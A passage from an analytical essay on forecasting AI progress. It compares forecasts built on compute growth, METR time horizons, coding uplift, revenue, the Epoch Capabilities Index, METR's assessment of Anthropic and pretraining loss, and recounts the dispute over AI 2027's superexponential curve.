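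growth rate of H = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Growth rates here are on a logarithmic scale, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. The power law is inferred from the data rather than simply assumed. Compute and horizons both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, which under the paper's assumptions could happen only if k stayed constant.

The estimates fit the long-run trend well. With k estimated at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95 for OpenAI, the horizon grows 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows 4x a year, horizons should grow about 3.4x, doubling in just under seven months. If compute grows only 2x a year, the doubling time rises to nearly 14 months.

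### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check that k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. For most of the 30 data points, they estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

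On logarithmic scales, the horizons rose roughly in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The researchers gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted the same slope to all. That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The line leveled off at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. A large model needs more text to make the best use of its compute. When the researchers counted only the compute that an efficiently trained model would have needed for the same result, the share explained rose to 95%. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97%.

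These results support a stable link between compute and horizons for models trained in the same way. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider them decisive, because they come from only two families and show some sign of diminishing returns. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the test also can't measure how reinforcement learning affects k.

### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information had reported. In those projections, compute keeps growing at about its earlier rate until around 2028, then grows more slowly.

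| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | about 2 years later |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | about 7 years later |

More demanding milestones have longer delays because more of the growth they require comes after growth has slowed. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon at any given time, so in 2028 it is further from the same milestone. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays. With the curve that fit the Llama and Qwen data best, the one-week milestone comes seven years late instead of two.

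Chips could therefore matter a lot to forecasts for around 2030. Growth in chip sales has already slowed, and the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute for many more years. An Automated Coder that needs a one-year horizon at 80% success would be delayed even longer than the milestones in the table.

But the calculation excludes the possibility that would do most to prevent a delay, a software-only takeoff in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of hardware. In the model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts would hold only until such a takeoff began.

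Adding human researchers to the model changes little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. With labor included, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labor could grow far faster. In the AI Futures Model, coding agents add to research labor and can partly offset a shortage of chips.

Recent evidence from Anthropic favors giving AI labor some role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x. METR thought that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, compute for experiments was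 not the only limit on progress. But outsiders can't check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Models also reached the one-week milestone much earlier than in Whitfill and colleagues' baseline. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubling every seven months, horizons would have reached 40 hours in early 2028. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of about a working week in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew at a steady 5x a year over the same period. The rate of horizon growth therefore roughly doubled without a matching change in compute growth, which a fixed ratio between the two can't explain.

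### The share owed to written reasoning

Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for the missing cause. They use more inference-time compute on each task, and Whitfill and colleagues left inference-time compute out of their totals. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, found that horizons double far more slowly when models work without written reasoning.

Comparing the two doubling times gives a rough idea of how much written reasoning has contributed. For example, if horizons doubled every four months with reasoning and every eight months without it, half of the doublings in a given period would depend on reasoning. A forecaster who attributed all of the growth to larger or better-trained base models would then overestimate their improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, by a factor of two.

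The other half of the gain comes partly from training models to use longer outputs well, because a weak model can fill pages without getting closer to an answer. METR hypothesized in a December research note that models differ in how much they benefit from extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is right, the contributions of training and inference-time compute can't be separated cleanly, because better training makes each additional token more useful.

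The distinction still matters for cost, because a company pays for a training run once but pays for long reasoning every time the model does a task. If horizons grow mainly because models write more, an agent may be able to do a month-long job well before companies can afford to run many copies of it. The AI Futures Model partly allows for this by limiting an Automated Coder to 5% of a company's compute.

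### Was the fast trend a one-time gain?

Some forecasters think rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning (RL) explains why task length has grown so fast since 2024. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* made this argument in early 2026, when METR's results for recent models implied that task length was doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing 10x a year, up from 3.3x on the old trend. Kokotajlo had given the same explanation the previous December and considered it more plausible than the start of a lasting acceleration.

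The argument depends on how small RL budgets were at first. Suppose a company spends 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining. It can increase RL compute a hundredfold while only doubling its total training compute, but another tenfold increase would multiply that doubled total by 5.5. Once RL makes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does, and horizon growth should return to roughly the old rate.

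OpenAI's models provide good evidence that RL made a large difference. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so their base models predicted text about equally well. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models.

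The effect of RL was more gradual than some people had expected. Greenblatt had thought it possible that RL would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so progress had become about 50% faster without a very large jump.

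*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, and that ratio would persist after growth slowed.

So far the slowdown has not appeared. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. With a seven-month doubling time, the best horizon would have been about 14 hours by November 2026, 11 months later. Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of about 40 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

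The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, but still much faster than the old seven-month trend. It rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about three hours in September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, doubling every four and a half months. Several commenters on *METR Time Horizons* thought that it had already returned to the seven-month trend after o3. A full return in 2027 remains possible.

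Even if the RL explanation is right about the past, it could have led to a wrong forecast for 2026, because pretraining began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. RL can't have caused this directly, because pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

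This improvement may itself be a one-time gain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research to chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud (around March 2026) in similar terms. On this account, OpenAI replaced one temporary source of growth with another, and the slowdown would come when it had used up the accumulated research.

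A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore has to argue both that RL spending will reach its limit and that companies will run out of new things to scale. Kwa lists four things they have scaled so far: pretraining, training on human feedback, RL for agents, and inference. He thinks one or two more could be enough to keep progress going.

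## The case for measures other than compute and task length

Disputes about why horizons grew so quickly matter less to forecasters who start from a different measure. The AI Futures Project had used METR's horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, but in August 2026 it gave more weight to another method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" of the old approach. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much easier each doubling becomes as effective compute grows, and their assumptions can lead to vastly different dates.

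The group's own estimates show how much the first problem matters. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years, while Lifland thought it would need more than a century. The gap is at least five doublings, which would take at least 20 months at a constant doubling time of four months. METR could not settle the disagreement by testing models, because its tasks at the time gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours.

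### Extrapolating uplift

The group's preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and a requirement of 20x for an Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

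time = 5 × log₂(19/1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift required | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
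| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

The 32x requirement comes from the full AI Futures Model, and using it instead of 20x delays the date by only four months. This supports the group's claim that the finishing point is much less uncertain for uplift than for horizons. But the starting point is uncertain. The table's values for present uplift range from 1.04x to 4x because the two main sources of evidence disagree by that much, and choosing one over the other moves the date by more than two and a half years.

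| | METR's study | Anthropic's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 open-source developers | Anthropic staff |
| Period | From August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Method | Timed tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random | Staff members' own estimates |
| Uplift | 1.04x for new participants, 1.2x for returning ones | 4x (geometric mean) |
| Likely direction of error | Too low | Too high |

METR (2026) asked developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. For the ten developers who had taken part in an earlier study, AI reduced working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new participants, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out AI having made no difference. In the earlier study, from the first half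 of 2025, AI had made tasks take 19% longer.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the experiment. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even if paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Time records were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much uplift had grown since early 2025.

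The survey of Anthropic's staff has the opposite problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, a 4x uplift would mean Anthropic gets as much from its AI systems as it would from having all its technical employees work four hours for every hour that passed, without burning out and without AI. The post considers this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

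Some of the gap may be real, because METR's participants used the tools available from August 2025, while Anthropic's staff assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had been using internally since February 2026. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise that also accounts for a private estimate by Greenblatt, who put the uplift for AI research labor as a whole at 1.7x.

Estimates of the doubling time come mostly from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Mythos Preview was well above the trend in Anthropic's capabilities, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this estimate to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

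If employees overstate the gain by the same proportion in both surveys, the estimated doubling time stays the same. But the bias may have differed between the surveys. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth could come from comparing different groups and averages.

Records of finished work offer a partial check. Epoch AI took code changes by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project and asked language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less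 or built it differently.

### Extrapolating revenue

The AI Futures Project also forecasts from the leading AI developer's revenue, which is easier to measure than uplift. It found that annualized revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, finds the index score that corresponds to that revenue, and uses the AI Futures Model to estimate when AI will reach that score. Because the method ties revenue to capability rather than to time, the forecast changes if data centers grow more slowly or AI speeds up research.

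Companies can earn more without better models by devoting more of their chips to customers or raising their margins. Combined revenue growth also depends on the mix of companies. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, and would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

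The forecasters expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow and used median rates of 5x to 7x a year. At those rates, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold, so a forecaster who underestimated the revenue needed for an Automated Coder by a factor of ten would predict its arrival that many months too early.

### How far the methods agreed

Estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

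The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Each method sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model converts this requirement into a date, so an error in projected compute growth would affect them all. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland also saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift estimates.

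The forecasters still disagreed with one another by more than two years:

| Forecaster | Median date for an Automated Coder | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's overall median is six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation gives. In the full model, AI speeds up research before the Automated Coder arrives, and uplift grows faster as AI approaches that milestone. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

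### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. Like METR's calculation of time horizons, it uses a statistical method similar to those used to score exams, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results instead of from human working time. Models that do well on hard benchmarks get high scores. Forecasters can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as overlapping results from enough other models link those benchmarks.

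The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than METR's software tasks and doesn't require spending weeks timing people on long projects. It also gives effective compute a firmer definition. An algorithm is better if it reaches the same capability with less compute, so measuring algorithmic progress requires a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project now displays ECI by default instead of effective compute. The project's model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August, the project put the current level at 161 points and the growth rate at 15 points a year.

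However, ECI points have no meaning outside the index. A scenario writer can't tell from a score of 175 whether a model could run a research project. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model behind the index, so growth that looks steady on this scale might look faster or slower on another. Individual scores are somewhat uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans more than five months of progress at 15 points a year.

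### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI, which can include unreleased models. AECI became the main public evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

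METR estimated that the company's AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits METR's overall judgment that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though that judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under alternative choices of method, and using models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, raises the opposite concern that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. Recent unreleased models made a smaller difference, raising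 the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, according to Mowshowitz.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders have little basis for checking this guess. Anthropic made many redactions in METR's report, which it said were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR described the kinds of evidence it could not publish and said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

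If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation:

1. Progress in effective compute comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.
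2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, or 4x to 9x.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the uplift needed now is about 10x.

Anthropic employees informally reported an uplift of about 12x, close to Cotra's figure. But the calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and staff estimates also produced the 4x figure that Redwood Research doubted. The agreement therefore only weakly supports either number.

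In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings and then offers another explanation for the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments was a likely cause. If so, researchers could have found better algorithms faster without the tenfold uplift that Cotra infers.

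### The forecasts move to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Adding 80% of AECI's extra 0.9x to the historical rate gives about the same number. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

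The new forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder. AIs reach it when a company would rather rely entirely on them than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

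| Method | What it projects | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Skill at choosing experiments, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Speedups reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift and ECI | How much more each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
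| Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of the simpler methods extrapolates time horizons. METR's graph could still have had some influence through the filtered AI Futures Model, because the forecasters kept the model's existing inputs. In August, horizons were one way to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, though they carried less weight than uplift. However, the group named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the change.

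The filtered model's date of February 2027 should be treated with some caution. The forecasters filter the model by running many simulations with different inputs and keeping only those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Few simulations pass, and in the typical one that does, AI matches a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. Filtering can find the inputs that best fit a surprising observation, but it can't correct a mistake in the model's structure. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because in most simulations that met only the November condition, the speedup grew faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months.

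Several of the other methods also depend on evidence from Anthropic. The automation trend comes from the company, and METR's estimate determines how much recent progress a forecaster has to explain. An overestimate of Anthropic's acceleration would make several of the dates too early, so their similarity is not strong confirmation.

The forecast also depends on automated AI research leading to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step. People who expect it to take a long time often argue that progress will be limited by things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. They could accept METR's findings in full and still hold this view.

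### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this measure, under the name log-perplexity. For each token in a test set, the base model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next:

log-perplexity = average of (−ln p)

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, averaged geometrically. At 0.69 the probability is 50%. (These percentages assume natural logarithms and one value per token, which is the usual convention.)

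In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the other techniques in AI development mostly harness it. He wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure for comparing models and setting safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

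A company can calculate a model's loss without human baselines, before it has turned the base model into a product. Unlike a count of chips, loss also reflects better use of compute. It can keep falling gradually after models have solved nearly every task in a benchmark.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to OpenAI, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

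How soon models reach that range depends on whether the recent acceleration lasts. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the old one.

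Loss has the same problem as a count of OOMs, because a forecaster needs a separate argument to say what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss also doesn't reflect what a company does after pretraining. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them more than a year apart and greatly improved its post-training in between.

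Comparisons between models can be unreliable too. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average, and OpenAI switched methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because their training data also differ. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that changes within one family of models matter most at first.

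These weaknesses matter more if governments or companies use loss to set limits. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who hopes AI developers will agree to common limits. He also quotes Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural measure for setting them. Another METR employee, speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

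Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, although Mowshowitz complained at the end of November that it had not named a specific alternative. A company might want such evaluations because a limit based on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 alike, even though o3 was far more capable.

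## Whether the task-length trend is steady, accelerating or an effect of the task suite

A forecaster who extends METR's trend has to choose its shape. If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential and appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic graph. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential and the line bends upward. The two shapes can look alike for years and still lead to very different forecast dates for advanced AI.

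In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of leading models from 2019 to 2025 better than a linear curve, which adds the same number of minutes every year, or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date. This counts against both extremes, but METR had only 11 leading models to fit, too few to rule out a slight acceleration or slowdown.

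### Why doublings might get shorter

An AI that could do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so if companies build such an AI, doublings have to get shorter beforehand. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa called this a good argument. But it concerns only the end of the trend, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether doublings start to shorten at a horizon of one day or one decade.

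METR's definition of the horizon also weakens the argument. METR measures how often an agent succeeds, regardless of how often people do. Its human contractors succeeded less often on longer tasks, so an AI that exactly matched them at every length would have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in their forecast for *AI 2027*, but thought horizons might still become extremely large.

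*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, avoids the problem by comparing models with people directly. It measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's contractors. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. Extrapolating the trend, the post estimates that models will reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. However, the contractors' pay encouraged them to give up early on hard tasks, which makes the contractors too easy to beat. The measure is also unstable because it depends on where the success curves for the model and for people cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either slope moves the crossing a long way.

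Cotra gives a more practical reason to expect shorter doublings. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might assign work and others carry it out, and together they could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

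Greenblatt expects shorter doublings to matter a lot eventually, but probably not before AI can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. People need different skills for a project of several months than for a week's work, but Greenblatt sees little difference between the skills needed for a few months and for a few years. AI's skills may also become this general only at longer task lengths than people's do. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10 to 15% chance that this effect would double the pace before AI reached the one-month milestone, and put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%.

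A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that training time could instead limit how fast horizons double. Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks, and an AI might need more than two months for one attempt at an eight-month task. If so, horizons of that length could hardly double every two months.

### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In mid-2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a critique of this choice.

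If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a × t/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

Here H₀ is the starting horizon. With the forecasters' middle values, T is 4.5 months and a is 0.1, so the exponent is about −6.6. The term in parentheses shrinks to zero after T/a, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. The formula gives no meaningful answer for later dates, and when titotal entered 2030, the result was a complex number.

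The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user reran the group's simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which put the AI 36 doublings further from the goal. The most likely date for a Superhuman Coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

As titotal accepted, a formula that breaks down in 2029 can still be a fair approximation before then. The more serious objection was that the data didn't favor this curve over others. To show this, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's results. The two fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters had also used exactly 10% in every simulation instead of a range, although few inputs affected the result more.

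Even the model's "exponential" option was superexponential in practice, because the model added a speedup from AI-assisted research to every curve. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent their model. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, because models are released closer together than they were developed.

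They kept the superexponential option. Lifland conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible and thought a forecast should include important effects even when data are lacking. The revised model lets doubling times start shortening at longer horizons, where Lifland considered the case for it much stronger. He thought that going from 100 years to 1,000, for example, would probably be much easier than going from one day to ten. The model also treats the size of the effect as uncertain. The resulting chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 was 25 to 40%. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out this kind of superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still put the chance above 10%.

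So far, later measurements fit a constant doubling time better than the original 10% rule. Even without any speedup from AI-assisted research, the 10% rule gives an 80% horizon of about seven hours in September 2026. A constant doubling time gives four hours, and the actual figure is about three. But this covers only four doublings, and a slower starting rate with some shortening of the doubling time would fit just as well.

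### The difficulty-growth parameter

The AI Futures Model represents possible acceleration or slowing with a parameter called the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor. The model ties horizons to effective compute rather than to calendar time, so the factor is the effective compute growth needed for one doubling of the horizon, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), divided by the growth needed for the previous doubling. At a value of 1, every doubling is equally hard. If effective compute grows steadily, horizon growth is superexponential when the factor is below 1, because doublings get easier, and slows when it is above 1, because they get harder.

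If the next doubling needs g OOMs and the factor is r, then n doublings need:

g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As a rough example, suppose the 80% horizon is three hours and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. If the next doubling needs a third of an order of magnitude, it takes four months. The table shows how long AI would then need to reach a horizon of one work year, Kokotajlo's April 2026 requirement for an Automated Coder, and a horizon of a century, slightly less than Lifland's December 2025 requirement.

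| Growth factor | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.0 | 3.1 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.1 | 4.8 years | 12.0 years |

The disagreement about the required horizon adds only about seven months if the factor is 0.9, but more than seven years if it is 1.1. In the full model, changing this parameter alone can shift the arrival date of the first Automated Coder by more than two decades, and according to Kwa's note for METR, there is little data for estimating it.

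More careful statistics can't make up for the lack of data on very long tasks. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's January 2026 results. The models predicted held-back results almost equally well, and their estimates of past progress were similar, but their forecasts differed greatly. The uncertainty is about how difficult very long tasks are for AI, and METR's tasks at the time reached only about 30 hours.

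### What changed when METR changed the tasks

A forecaster might also doubt that the trend has sped up at all. METR's January 2026 update offers a test, because METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models on a changed task suite. To make the new suite, TH1.1, it removed 15 tasks from the original (TH1), revised 53 and added 73. The table gives METR's doubling times, with confidence intervals in parentheses where METR published them.

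| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed between TH1 and TH1.1, partly because METR reused the TH1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, TH1.1 gives 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2. The TH1 interval for these models includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days, so a cautious forecaster could have attributed the faster recent growth to chance, but the TH1.1 interval excludes 196 days. By this comparison, much of the statistical case for an acceleration since 2023 came from changing the tasks.

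The trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose:

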